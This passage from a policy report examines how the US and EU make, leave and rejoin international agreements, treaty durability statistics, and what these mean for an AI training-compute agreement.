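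Galbraith's reading seems more persuasive, since the 1992 resolution contains nothing that would make it lapse. Michael Gerrard, who founded a centre for climate law at Columbia University, notes that no court has ruled on it, and that judges might treat rejoining as a political question too, in which case the president's decision to rejoin would stand. Even the Center for Biological Diversity accepts, in *Trump Illegally Quits World's Bedrock Climate Treaty* (2026), that the next president could reverse the exit.

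Opponents of rejoining could act in advance by getting the Senate to repeal its resolution or Congress to pass a law cancelling it. Neither looks likely before the 2028 election, because Democrats control both houses from January.

A president also needs a treaty to rejoin. In 2020, Trump withdrew the United States from the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Galbraith argued on Lawfare that Joe Biden could rejoin it by relying on the Senate's 1993 consent. The Biden administration decided in May 2021 not to return, and Russia left that December.

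The problem would be worse for an AI agreement between only the United States and China. If either country left, the agreement would end, and a later president would have to persuade China to make a new one. An agreement with many members, such as the one MIRI proposes, could continue after the United States left, so there would still be an agreement to rejoin.

### Who can end an agreement approved by statute

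John Yoo has argued that a president cannot leave a congressional-executive agreement without Congress, because presidents cannot repeal acts of Congress. He also thinks that making a trade agreement requires a statute. Others argue only that a president cannot leave trade agreements without Congress, based on Congress's power over foreign commerce.

Bradley thinks both arguments lead to an implausible result. Almost everyone agrees that the president and Senate could have made NAFTA as a treaty. NAFTA allowed any member to leave on six months' notice, and if two-thirds of the Senate had approved it, most lawyers would have accepted that a president acting alone could give that notice. It would be strange if the president lost that power because the agreement had gone through the easier procedure.

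One reply to the argument that only Congress can repeal a statute is that the agreement and the statute approving it are separate. Congress can approve an agreement, but the president has to give the country's formal consent to the other country. If the president withdraws that consent, the statute remains law. Presidents have also long ended commercial treaties without asking Congress. Franklin Roosevelt ended one with Italy in 1936, and Ronald Reagan ended one with Nicaragua in 1985.

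Congress seems to have accepted that not every exit requires its approval, because many of its trade laws state what will happen if an agreement ends. Most provisions of the law that carried out the trade agreement with South Korea expire when the agreement does. For some other agreements, including NAFTA, the Trade Act of 1974 keeps the agreed tariff rates in place for a year after an exit unless the president restores the old ones sooner. Congress would have little need for such clauses if it had to approve every exit, because it could settle these matters when it voted.

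Clauses of this kind raise a separate constitutional problem. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president cancel individual items in spending bills. A president's letter to South Korea that also ends the effect of an American statute may look like a use of the same power. According to Leynov (2023), Bradley replies that Congress has extra freedom to delegate power in foreign affairs and has long accepted presidential exits. But Bradley relies more on a simpler point, that Congress itself made the statute depend on the agreement, so a president who leaves is triggering a condition that Congress wrote.

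If Congress includes no such condition, the implementing statute normally stays in force until Congress repeals it. The president can withdraw the United States from the agreement but cannot exempt American companies from the statute. This holds for any approval route, including a Senate treaty. The statute can end with the agreement, however, if judges conclude that Congress meant it to last only that long.

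For an AI agreement, whether the implementing statute survives withdrawal might matter more than who can send the withdrawal letter. Suppose Congress made it a crime to train a model above 10^24 FLOP without a licence, and a later president left the agreement. If the statute survived, American companies would still have to obey the cap, and the president would need Congress to lift it. That would reassure China, but it might alarm members of Congress, since American companies could end up under a cap that no longer applied to Chinese ones. As a compromise, the statute could lapse if China left or seriously broke the agreement, but stay in force if the United States left by choice.

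### How a later statute overrides an agreement

Congress can also undo an agreement's effect at home while the United States remains a party. American courts give federal statutes and treaties with domestic legal force equal status, so if the two conflict, the later one prevails. This later-in-time rule also applies to congressional-executive agreements.

In US law, Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute that contradicts it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1889 in the case of Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer who had lived in San Francisco for about twelve years. He had visited China with a certificate that entitled him to return, and treaties of 1868 and 1880 protected the right of Chinese residents like him to come and go. While he was sailing back in 1888, Congress cancelled all such certificates, and officials refused to let him land. The Court accepted that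 the new law contradicted the treaties but upheld it because Congress had passed it later.

The rule can also work in a treaty's favour. A new treaty overrides an older statute, but only if judges can apply the treaty directly, and most of an AI treaty would probably need implementing legislation. The main risk to the treaty would be later acts of Congress. A new statute could raise the compute cap, or one sentence in a spending bill could deny money to the inspectors.

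A statute that conflicts with an agreement would put the United States in breach, because the country would still owe its partners what it had promised. Presidents have sometimes withdrawn from a treaty to resolve such a conflict. In 1899, President McKinley withdrew from parts of a treaty with Switzerland after a clash with a federal statute.

### The law against leaving NATO

Congress has tried to stop the president from unilaterally leaving one treaty, the 1949 North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO. A law it passed in December 2023 forbids the president to suspend, terminate, denounce or withdraw from the treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. Tim Kaine, a Democrat, sponsored the measure with Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator and now Trump's Secretary of State. The Senate passed it by 87 to 13 as part of the annual defence bill,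 so the vote is an imperfect measure of support for the NATO clause.

After Trump threatened to leave NATO, Goldsmith asked Bradley in *Can Trump Pull Out of NATO?* whether the law would bind Trump. Goldsmith, who once led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, had no doubt that the office would tell Trump he could ignore the law. In a 2020 opinion on the Open Skies Treaty, the office concluded that Congress cannot regulate a president's decision to use a treaty's withdrawal clause. Congress had required four months' warning before the government gave notice of leaving Open Skies. The first Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the United States was out by the end of November.

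Bradley thinks the NATO law is probably valid. The *Restatement* recognises a president's power to leave an agreement only where Congress has not limited it. Bradley also found that the Justice Department had changed its position. Its 2018 opinion on leaving NAFTA relied partly on Congress not having restricted withdrawal, which would not have mattered if Congress had no power to impose a restriction.

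The best precedent for the president is *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). Congress had passed a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem list Israel as their place of birth on their passports. The executive branch refused to carry it out, and the Supreme Court sided with the president, who alone decides which governments to recognise and what territory they hold. Bradley sees two differences between recognising governments and ending treaties. Presidents had always recognised governments without Congress, but they need the Senate to make a treaty. They had also resisted Congress's attempts to interfere with recognition, but spent most of the nineteenth century asking for approval to end treaties. He adds that the Senate could probably have attached the same restriction to its consent in 1949, and it is hard to see why Congress as a whole should have less power than the Senate.

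Goldsmith broadly agrees but is more cautious about how judges would approach the case. In *Zivotofsky*, the Court simply asked whether the power belonged to the president alone. It did not seem to apply the especially heavy burden that lawyers often assume a president carries when defying a statute.

Someone would still have to bring the case, and courts have become very reluctant to let members of Congress sue the executive. Bradley would therefore look for plaintiffs who stood to lose money, such as American companies with long-term NATO contracts or Americans who work for the alliance. The treaty requires a year's notice, which might give a court time to rule before the exit took effect.

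Nevitt and Patel doubt that judges would decide even then, given how *Goldwater* and the missile treaty case ended, but no statute forbade the exit in either case. Powell's deciding vote in *Goldwater* depended on Congress not having acted, and in 2012, in an earlier round of the *Zivotofsky* dispute, the Supreme Court held that whether a president must obey a statute is a question for judges. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) records that Bradley and Goldsmith had argued before the NATO law passed that such a ban would make a ruling substantially more likely.

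A president who is barred from leaving NATO could still do very little to defend an ally, because the treaty lets each member decide what action it considers necessary when another is attacked.

Congress could put a similar ban in the law approving an AI agreement. Companies with contracts to monitor data centres would lose income if the United States left, which might give them the standing to sue that opponents of the climate exit lacked. China would mainly gain time and a chance of a court order from such a clause, but it could not safely assume that a determined president would obey the law before a court ruled.

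### Exit and return by each American route

The table assumes that the president follows the agreement's withdrawal terms. Rejoining always requires willing partners too, and reviving a two-party agreement that has ended requires the other side to consent again.

| Form | Who can end the commitment | How fast | What survives in domestic law | What rejoining takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | The president alone, on the mainstream view | After the treaty's notice period; a year for the climate convention | Implementing statutes, unless Congress tied them to the treaty | A new formal document from the president, probably relying on the old Senate consent |
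| Senate treaty with a statutory ban on exit, such as NATO's | The president with two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress, if the ban is valid | After the notice period; a year for NATO | The same as for other Senate treaties | Probably the same as for other Senate treaties |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Probably the president alone | After the notice period; six months for NAFTA | The implementing statute, until Congress repeals it or its own terms end it | The president's consent if the old authorisation still stands; otherwise a new act of Congress |
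| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | After any notice period in the agreement | Existing statutes, and regulations until an agency changes them | A new commitment by the president |
| Non-binding instrument | The president alone | Usually at once | Existing statutes, and regulations until an agency changes them | A new political promise by the president |

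## Do Senate-approved treaties last longer? The statistical evidence

A president can probably withdraw from either a Senate treaty or a congressional-executive agreement by sending a letter. One kind might still last longer in practice, and American scholars have made opposite predictions about which one.

### Two predictions

Lisa Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*, argues that other governments can treat a president's decision to seek Senate approval as evidence that the president means to comply with an agreement. Winning two-thirds of the Senate takes time and concessions, and the attempt may fail publicly. A president who expected to abandon the agreement as soon as it became inconvenient would have little reason to go through this process, because an agreement made without the Senate is equally binding under international law. On this theory, treaties should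 outlast other agreements.

Oona Hathaway, who would use statutes for nearly all international agreements, expects agreements approved by statute to be at least as reliable as Senate-approved treaties. She argues first that Congress can approve such an agreement and pass the implementing legislation in one vote, whereas many treaties need a second vote for implementation, which may never happen. Her second argument is that a president would find it harder to leave an agreement that both houses had approved. Bradley's work on withdrawal weakens the second argument but not the first.

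Edward Swaine (2019) points out in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that Hathaway and Martin were comparing different things. Hathaway had in mind agreements that Congress approves after they are negotiated, which are rare. Martin compared treaties with executive agreements of every kind, most of which rest on a statute that Congress had already passed, sometimes decades earlier. Both could be right if an agreement is about as reliable as a treaty when Congress approves it after negotiation, but not when it rests on an earlier statute.

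### Following 7,966 agreements

The State Department publishes *Treaties in Force*, a list of the international agreements that bind the United States. Julian Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) uses it to follow 7,966 agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012. A companion guide lists the agreements dropped since the previous edition, and Nyarko counted these as ended. The end dates are therefore slightly rough. For example, START I, a nuclear arms treaty with Moscow, expired in December 2009 but did not leave the list until the 2011 edition. The study stops at 2012 because the department published no separate editions for the next two years.

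Senate treaties made up 5% of the agreements, roughly 400. They accounted for 94% of extradition agreements, 17% of human rights agreements and 1% of defence agreements. About 20% of all the agreements had ended by 2012.

Nyarko could not simply compare average lifetimes, because most of the agreements were still in force when the study stopped. A treaty signed in 2010 and still in force in 2012 might last another fifty years. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a drug trial finishes while many patients are still alive, and they handle it with survival analysis, which uses the fact that a patient lived *at least* that long. Nyarko applied the most common method of this kind, the Cox proportional hazards model:

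h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the hazard, the rate at which agreements still in force at age t end. The baseline hazard, h₀(t), is common to all agreements and can rise or fall with age in any pattern. Each x describes a feature of the agreement; for example, x₁ is 1 for a Senate treaty and 0 for an executive agreement. Each β measures how much its feature raises or lowers the hazard.

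If β₁ were zero, the form of an agreement would make no difference. If it were −1.2, which is close to Nyarko's estimates, a treaty's hazard would be about 30% (exp(−1.2)) of that of an otherwise identical executive agreement. The model assumes that this ratio is the same at every age, which is why statisticians call it "proportional". Nyarko tested this assumption and found that it failed for 31 of the 264 variables, but not for the treaty variable.

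The other variables are controls, which account for differences between agreements other than their form. Nyarko controlled for the president who signed each agreement, the partner country and the subject, sorted into 38 groups. If treaties lasted longer only because presidents tended to use them for long-lived subjects such as extradition, the subject controls should have made the gap disappear. Nyarko also controlled for divided government and for the president's strength in the Senate. One measure of that strength was the number of seats held by the president's party multiplied by how often its members voted together, minus the same figure for the opposition.

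Treaties lasted significantly longer in every version of the model. A second model, designed for data recorded once a year, produced the same result.

### From thirty years to one presidential term

The main estimate is that a typical agreement concluded in 1982 had about a 15% chance of ending by 2012 if it was a treaty, and about 50% if it was an executive agreement. "Typical" means a defence agreement with Mexico signed under Ronald Reagan, because those were the most common subject, partner country and president in the data. Presidents almost never make defence agreements as treaties, so the 15% is largely the model's projection from treaties on other subjects.

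A partner deciding whether to trust the United States on AI would care more about the next presidential term than about thirty years. The thirty-year estimates can be converted to four-year ones if agreements end at a constant yearly rate, λ. The chance of surviving T years is then exp(−λT), so λ is −ln(chance of surviving) ÷ T. This gives −ln(0.50) ÷ 30, or about 2.3% a year, for an executive agreement and −ln(0.85) ÷ 30, or about 0.5% a year, for a treaty. The chance of ending within four years is 1 − exp(−4λ).

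| | Senate treaty | Executive agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending within 30 years | 15% | 50% |
| Yearly rate, if constant | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Chance of ending within one four-year term | 2% | 9% |

The 50% figure for executive agreements is probably too high. In a preprint of the study, Nyarko also gives the same typical agreement a 14% chance of ending if it is a treaty and a 40% chance if it is an executive agreement, reading both from a different curve. The 15% and 50% appear to be cumulative hazards, the yearly rates added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard is close to a probability when it is small but overstates it when it is large. A hazard of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%, which is close to the preprint's 40%. If 40% is right, a typical executive agreement ends at a rate of about 1.7% a year and has a 7% chance of ending within one term.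 The figures for treaties barely change.

The assumption of a constant rate is crude. The agreements that ended had lasted 7.3 years on average. A constant rate over this period would have produced an average closer to ten, so agreements seem to have been more likely to end when they were young. Political risk also changes abruptly, since an agreement may be safe under the president who signed it but in serious danger when an opponent takes office. A 9% chance per term averages over both situations, so it would be a poor guide for a Chinese official who knew which one applied.

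### Which executive agreements end sooner

*Treaties in Force* does not distinguish sole executive agreements from those that rest on a statute. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to search decades of legislation for the authority behind each agreement. The distinction matters because few lawyers think a president could replace most treaties with sole executive agreements. If sole executive agreements were the ones ending early, the gap in durability between treaties and executive agreements would not be evidence about agreements backed by Congress.

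Nyarko addressed this by assuming the worst case for his finding, that sole executive agreements were the shortest-lived agreements in the data. Earlier studies had put them at 5 to 6% of the total. He removed the shortest-lived agreements and ran the model again, repeating this for every share up to 10%. Treaties still lasted significantly longer. The test is demanding because some sole executive agreements must have lasted a long time, and the result makes it unlikely that these agreements account for the gap.

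Unlike the preprint, the published version separately tests the agreements that Congress approved after they were negotiated, using a list Hathaway compiled for the years up to 2000. *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, “Giving the Treaty a Purpose”* (Harlan Cohen, 2019) summarises the result as showing that these agreements may last about as long as treaties, while those made under an earlier authorisation tend to end sooner.

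This may be the study's most useful finding for an AI agreement. If Congress voted on a finished text, as it did for the USMCA, the agreement would belong to the group that lasted about as long as treaties. The evidence fits Hathaway's prediction fairly well, and Martin's holds mainly when treaties are compared with agreements that no legislator had voted on individually.

However, the group is very small and mostly concerns trade. Only five of the laws on the list dealt with anything else, and only one of those five was passed to approve a particular agreement, the 1985 nuclear agreement with China.

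### Agreements designed to expire

Barbara Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that Nyarko left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant the agreement to last. A survival model counts every ending as a failure, but many agreements end because they reach the date the parties chose, and often a new agreement replaces them.

Under a 1954 food aid law, the United States sold surplus crops to poorer countries through short agreements that listed the goods and quantities. It made four with Taiwan by 1967. All four included cotton, but some of the later ones left out tobacco and tallow. Nyarko's method would count a series like this as several failures, although the two governments were cooperating throughout.

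Her other example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which divided the export market into national quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers wanted room for the growth they expected. They could agree because the quotas would expire and everyone could bargain again. An agreement with no end date would probably have failed at the start. Governments revised the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% over that time.

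To show that this could affect Nyarko's result, Koremenos used a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions, such as commodity prices, and to have a fixed term. Both differences were statistically significant despite the small sample.

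Her evidence shows that intended duration, the variable missing from Nyarko's model, is closely related to the form of an agreement, so some of the gap he found must come from it. She did not rerun his model with intended duration included, so we don't know how much. Nyarko's controls for subject would account for part of the effect, since they mostly compare food aid agreements with other agreements on farming. He could also reasonably reply that governments may choose a short term because they doubt each other. In that case the expiry date is itself a sign of weak commitment, and controlling for it would hide part of what he wants to measure.

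Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the kind of uncertainty that Koremenos thinks calls for a fixed term. Nobody can say what a model trained with 10^24 FLOP will be able to do in five years. A five-year agreement with planned renegotiation might win more support than a permanent one, though it would look less durable in a study like Nyarko's. The danger is that the agreement could expire before its successor takes effect. New START entered into force fourteen months after START I expired, and a gap that long in a cap on AI training would be enough time for several large training runs.

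### A long life and a strong commitment

Swaine notes that *Treaties in Force* does not record why an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, its partner may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Only the first reflects badly on American reliability. The list also includes agreements that a party is violating and what he calls "zombie pacts", which no longer matter to anyone. The UN climate convention, for example, is still in force for the United States, which has largely stopped taking part in it.

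This limits how far the study can test Hathaway's claim. She worries mainly that Congress may never pass the laws needed to carry out a treaty. A treaty without those laws remains in force and so counts as a success in the study, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did before Congress passed its implementing law.

Some agreements last because they require little. Koremenos compares the coffee agreements, which made the United States depart from its free-market principles, with the UN convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date. She thinks the coffee agreements were arguably the deeper commitment, though the United States approved both as treaties. An AI treaty that required only annual talks might easily outlive one that required data centres to close.

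### Whether the signal explains the gap

If treaties last longer because they are hard to pass, as Martin's theory implies, the gap between treaties and executive agreements should be widest when the president has little support in the Senate. A test in the preprint weakly supports this prediction. When support was low, the estimate of β₁ was −1.315, which puts the hazard for a treaty at 27% of that for an executive agreement. When support was high, the estimate was −1.171, or 31%. The difference is small, and Nyarko called the result preliminary because no president in the period could have passed a treaty without votes from the other party. The preprint nonetheless made stronger claims about signalling than the published version does.

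A president's choice of route can send a signal to foreign governments only if they know about it before they commit themselves, and Swaine doubts that they usually do. He looked at three cases that scholars cite as examples of other countries insisting on a Senate treaty. In two of them, SALT II and the 2002 nuclear agreement with Russia, American senators had demanded a treaty. In the third, the Philippines did want the US Senate to consider an agreement on American bases, but the US government resisted, and the Philippine Senate then rejected the deal.

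Treaties could last longer than other agreements even if they were no harder to make. In a short summary of the study, Nyarko compares the treaty to a "pinky promise" between children. Linking little fingers takes no effort, but if a child always keeps pinky promises and sometimes breaks ordinary ones, other children learn to trust the pinky promise, and the child has a reason to preserve that trust. Presidents may likewise reserve treaties for long-term commitments because other governments have come to expect that. A president who used a treaty for an AI agreement would benefit from some of that reputation, but the next president might not care about preserving it.

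### Which agreements reach the Senate

The gap may instead come from selection, meaning that presidents send the Senate agreements that would have lasted under any form. Suppose, for example, that form makes no difference, and that safe agreements end at 0.5% a year and risky ones at 2.5%. If presidents sent only safe agreements to the Senate, and nine in ten of their other agreements were risky, treaties would end at 0.5% a year and executive agreements at 2.3%, the same rates as in the headline estimate.

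Something like this seems to happen. Nearly all the treaties the Senate approved from 2013 to 2018 were routine ones that no senator opposed. Cohen suggests that presidents are more willing to risk a Senate vote when an agreement is a low priority, and use a faster route when time matters. He points out that supporters of the UN disabilities convention presented it as a restatement of existing American law.

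The published version partly answers this objection, because adding the controls for subject did not change the estimates much. To explain the whole gap, selection would have to be stronger among agreements on the same subject, such as two tax agreements, than between subjects as different as tax and arms control. That seems unlikely, though nobody can rule it out without knowing why presidents chose each route.

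Even modest selection effects would matter for an AI treaty, because it would not be a typical Senate-approved treaty. Extradition treaties last partly because no industry or party wants to end them. A cap on AI training would face powerful opposition from the start, and that opposition would continue after Senate approval.

### Presidents since 2017

Nyarko's data end before Donald Trump took office and withdrew the United States from several prominent agreements. Extending the study might not show much change. If about 350 of the treaties in the data were still in force and ended at 0.5% a year, fewer than two would end in a typical year. Three exits in eight years, from the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the climate convention, might barely change that average, although two were from well-known arms-control treaties.

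The study counts every agreement equally, so its averages mostly describe routine agreements that no president has a reason to end. An AI agreement with China would be much more vulnerable. Its survival would probably depend less on its legal form than on whether both parties in Congress had supported it, and a vote on a statute can show that support as well as a vote on a treaty. For example, the USMCA, which was approved by statute, passed the Senate by a wider margin than the New START treaty.

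## How the European Union concludes agreements

No one in the European Union can make or end an international agreement alone, whereas an American president often can. The European Commission, the EU's executive, usually negotiates agreements. The Council decides on them, and on most important subjects the European Parliament must consent. Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two main founding treaties, sets out the procedure.

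How long approval takes depends largely on whether the EU has the legal power, or *competence*, to make the whole agreement itself. If it does, only these three institutions need to act. If part of the agreement falls under the member states' powers, it becomes a mixed agreement, and all 27 of them must ratify it too.

### From mandate to conclusion

1. The Commission recommends that the Council open negotiations. If the agreement is wholly or mainly about foreign and security policy, the EU's foreign policy chief does this instead.
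2. The Council authorises the talks, names the negotiator and can issue written directives. This is the mandate.
3. The negotiator settles a text with the other side. A committee of national officials usually follows the talks, and Parliament has a right to information at every stage.
4. The Council decides whether to sign. In the same decision it can provide for provisional application, and Parliament has no vote on either.
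5. Parliament votes on whether to consent, if the subject requires it. It can't amend the text.
6. The Council adopts a decision concluding the agreement, and the EU then ratifies it.

Parliament must consent to agreements on any subject where it passes EU laws jointly with the Council, including trade and most regulation of commercial AI. It must also consent if an agreement has important budgetary implications or sets up institutions for cooperation, as an AI agreement with an international inspectorate probably would. On most other subjects, the Council only has to consult Parliament.

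The Council mostly votes by qualified majority, as the Council of the EU's *International agreements and the role of the Council* explains. A qualified majority is at least 55% of the member states, currently 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a decision takes at least four states, so neither France nor Germany can do it alone. Some agreements need unanimity, chiefly association agreements, which create a close institutional partnership with another country, and agreements on subjects where the EU needs unanimity to adopt its own rules, such as foreign policy and tax.

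| Type of agreement | Council | European Parliament | National ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade or commercial AI, with the EU as the only party | Qualified majority | Consent | None |
| Association agreement | Unanimity | Consent | Usually all 27 states, because most are mixed |
| Foreign and security policy only, with the EU as the only party | Unanimity | Information, but no vote | None |
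| Mixed agreement | Depends on the subject; usually consensus in practice | Consent on most subjects | All 27 states |

Article 218 sets no overall deadline, although Parliament and the Council can agree on a time limit for consent in an urgent case. Translation takes time because the EU has 24 official languages. The Commission wants to reduce this delay by sending trade agreements to governments and Parliament in English only, but France was expected to oppose this, according to Euronews' *French blockade looms over EU plan to speed up trade deals* (2026).

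The procedure is better suited to an agreement whose compute thresholds change. Article 218(7) lets the Council authorise the negotiator in advance to approve changes made by a body that the agreement sets up. For instance, the Council could let the Commission accept any training ceiling between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP without another vote in Parliament. The EU would still need a matching rule in its own law to bind companies. The AI Act lets the Commission change the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP unless Parliament or the Council objects, but the EU would need new legislation to turn that threshold into a ceiling.

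### When the EU can act alone

The EU has exclusive competence over trade. It also gains exclusive competence over other agreements if they could affect its common rules or change their scope. Without this rule, a member state could promise another country something that contradicted EU law. Where the EU and its members share competence, the Council can often choose whether the EU acts alone. If an agreement covers anything within the member states' exclusive competence, they have to join it as well.

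In 2017 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied these rules to a trade agreement with Singapore and found that the EU could not conclude it alone. The member states shared competence over a few parts of the agreement, including a system for investors to sue governments. The EU moved the investment rules into a separate mixed agreement. The trade agreement entered into force in November 2019, while the investment agreement still had to go through the national parliaments.

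The AI Act gives the EU a strong claim to exclusive competence over agreements on commercial AI. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which asked the Council to conclude an AI convention, describes the Act as fully harmonising the rules for placing AI systems on the EU market. In *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the Council of the EU accepted that the convention largely overlapped with the Act and could affect EU rules, and concluded that only the EU should become a party.

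That argument is weaker for a cap on training. The AI Act mainly governs AI that companies put on the market or use, and it exempts most research, testing and development before that point. A government that wanted its own parliament to vote could argue that a cap would not affect the Act. The Commission could reply that the Act already affects training, because developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold. The Council left the question open in its 2026 decision, which calls for a new assessment of competence for each future AI agreement.

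An agreement that restricted the chip supply chain would need Dutch cooperation, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. The EU has common rules on exporting goods with military uses, but national authorities decide on the licences, and the Netherlands added its own controls on ASML's machines in 2023.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

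The EU has already taken one AI treaty through the whole procedure. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up a convention that requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use or regulate AI. The EU signed it on 5 September 2024.

The Commission proposed conclusion nine months later, on 3 June 2025. The Council of the EU began formally requesting Parliament's consent in late July, with its *Written procedure* (2025). Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council concluded the convention on 21 April, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May.

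The EU therefore took 20 months from signature to ratification, even though the treaty had broad support and the EU planned to implement it through existing laws. If the trend that Kwa and colleagues measured had continued over those months, the length of software tasks that AI could complete would have grown about sevenfold. No rule required most of this delay, and the EU moved much faster on the Paris Agreement in 2016.

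The convention is still not in force. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, and then a wait of at least three months. Of the 21 signatories listed in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*), only the EU had ratified by late October 2026. The list includes the United States, which signed under Joe Biden, but not China.

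All 27 EU member states belong to the Council of Europe, but the EU itself does not. If the EU joins the convention without them, the three ratifications required from Council of Europe members have to come from countries outside the EU, such as Britain, Norway and Ukraine. The EU also wants 27 votes in the convention's governing conference. If it doesn't get them, the Council of the EU wants the Commission to propose letting the member states join after all.

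### Military and national-security uses

The convention was relatively easy for the EU to conclude because it excludes national security. The EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. When the Council concluded the convention, it told the Commission to avoid discussing such uses at meetings of the parties.

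The EU could conclude an agreement on military AI under its foreign and security policy, which would require unanimity in the Council. Parliament would have no vote if the agreement covered only that policy. Alternatively, the member states could sign the agreement themselves and ratify it under their 27 national procedures. France, the only EU country with nuclear weapons, would probably want to sign for itself.

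A few military clauses in a mainly commercial agreement might not change the voting rule. In 2018 the Court annulled a Council decision taken under a partnership agreement with Kazakhstan because the Council had insisted on unanimity over foreign-policy provisions that were only incidental. A promise to consult about military AI might also count as incidental, but it would be much harder to argue that a ban on large training runs by the armed forces does.

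The EU could instead put the commercial cap in one agreement and the military limits in another. The cap could then take effect without waiting for 27 ratifications. But the United States and China would have to decide whether to observe a commercial cap while European armed forces remained free to train any AI system.

### Canada and nine years of provisional application

The EU's trade agreement with Canada shows how a single region can delay a mixed agreement. The Commission thought that the EU could conclude the agreement alone, but in 2016 it gave in to national governments and proposed it as a mixed agreement. Belgium's federal government then could not sign because it needed approval from the country's regional parliaments, and Wallonia, a region of about 3.6 million people, refused. Wallonia agreed after it received written assurances, and the EU and Canada signed on 30 October 2016.

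The European Parliament consented to the EU's trade agreement with Canada (CETA) in February 2017, and most of the agreement has applied provisionally since 21 September of that year. The main exception is investment protection, including a new system of tribunals for investors, which has to wait for full ratification. Belgium asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the tribunals were compatible with EU law, and in April 2019 the Court found that they were. By 2025 about ten member states had still not ratified the agreement.

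National parliaments have no deadline for ratifying, and provisional application reduces the pressure on them because exporters already have their tariff cuts. A government that expects to lose a ratification vote can avoid holding one. The Cypriot parliament voted against the agreement in 2020 and the French Senate did so in 2024, but provisional application continued. When the EU signed, the Council recorded that it would end provisional application if a country's ratification failed "permanently and definitively" and its government formally notified the EU. Neither Cyprus nor France has sent that notice.

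For nine years, Canada has therefore had most of what it negotiated, although the agreement has never entered into force. An AI agreement might work in much the same way if its most important parts were within the EU's competence. If the other parties cared most about military limits, provisional application by the EU would give them much less.

### The dispute over Mercosur

The EU split its agreement with Mercosur, the South American bloc of Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, into two texts to try to avoid a repeat of the Canadian delay. The Council authorised talks in 1999, they finished in December 2024, and the Commission presented the two texts in September 2025. The partnership agreement is mixed and covers politics, cooperation and trade. The interim agreement contains essentially the same trade terms, but the EU can conclude it alone, and it will lapse when the partnership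 agreement enters into force.

On 9 January 2026 the Council authorised the signature and provisional application of the interim agreement with Mercosur, over the opposition of France, Poland and three other states. The two sides signed on 17 January. Four days later Parliament voted by 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Court whether the agreements were compatible with the EU's founding treaties. Members cannot vote on consent until the Court replies, according to the European Parliament's *EU-Mercosur* (2026).

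The European Parliament's *Request for opinion from the Court of Justice* (2026) argues that splitting the Mercosur agreement may have been unlawful. The 1999 mandate was for an association agreement, which would have needed unanimity in the Council, and the Council said in 2018 that it would remain mixed. By separating the trade terms, the Commission removed each government's veto and each national parliament's vote on them. Parliament also objected to a clause that would let Mercosur countries seek compensation when a new EU law reduced the benefits they expected from the deal, even if the law did not breach the deal.

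The voting rule for the partnership agreement is open to argument. Parliament's resolution describes the agreement as needing unanimity. But the Council of the EU authorised its signature through *Council Decision (EU) 2026/185* (2026), which cites the treaty articles on trade, transport, development and economic cooperation, which normally allow a qualified majority. The decision does not cite the article on association agreements. The choice of legal basis can therefore determine whether a single government has a veto.

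The request to the Court did not stop provisional application. The Council had empowered the European Commission to begin once the first Mercosur country ratified the agreement, and Argentina and Uruguay ratified it in late February. In *Provisional application of the EU-Mercosur agreement* (2026), the Commission said it would go ahead but acknowledged that full conclusion still needed Parliament's consent. The trade terms have applied since 1 May, three and a half months after signature.

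Poland sued on 10 May to annul the Council's decision and asked the Court to suspend it in the meantime. The Court's vice-president refused on 29 September because Poland had not shown that waiting for a judgment would cause serious and irreparable damage. Even if a decision later proved unlawful, that alone would not establish such damage, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application* (2026). Poland's main case continues. The opinion that Parliament requested could take until early 2028, according to MercoPress' *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026).

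If that opinion goes against the agreements, they cannot enter into force unless the parties amend them or the member states change the EU's founding treaties. By then the trade terms may have applied for almost two years.

Three and a half months would be a good result for an AI agreement, and faster than the US Senate's approval of the INF Treaty. But the EU can cut a tariff by instructing customs officers, whereas a cap on AI training needs a law that binds companies. The AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force. In an economic emergency, the Council can act on a Commission proposal without Parliament. It used this power in the summer of 2022 to adopt a plan to reduce gas consumption in just over two weeks. Governments could try to use the same power for an AI cap, but that would stretch its purpose, which is to address economic difficulties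 such as supply shortages.

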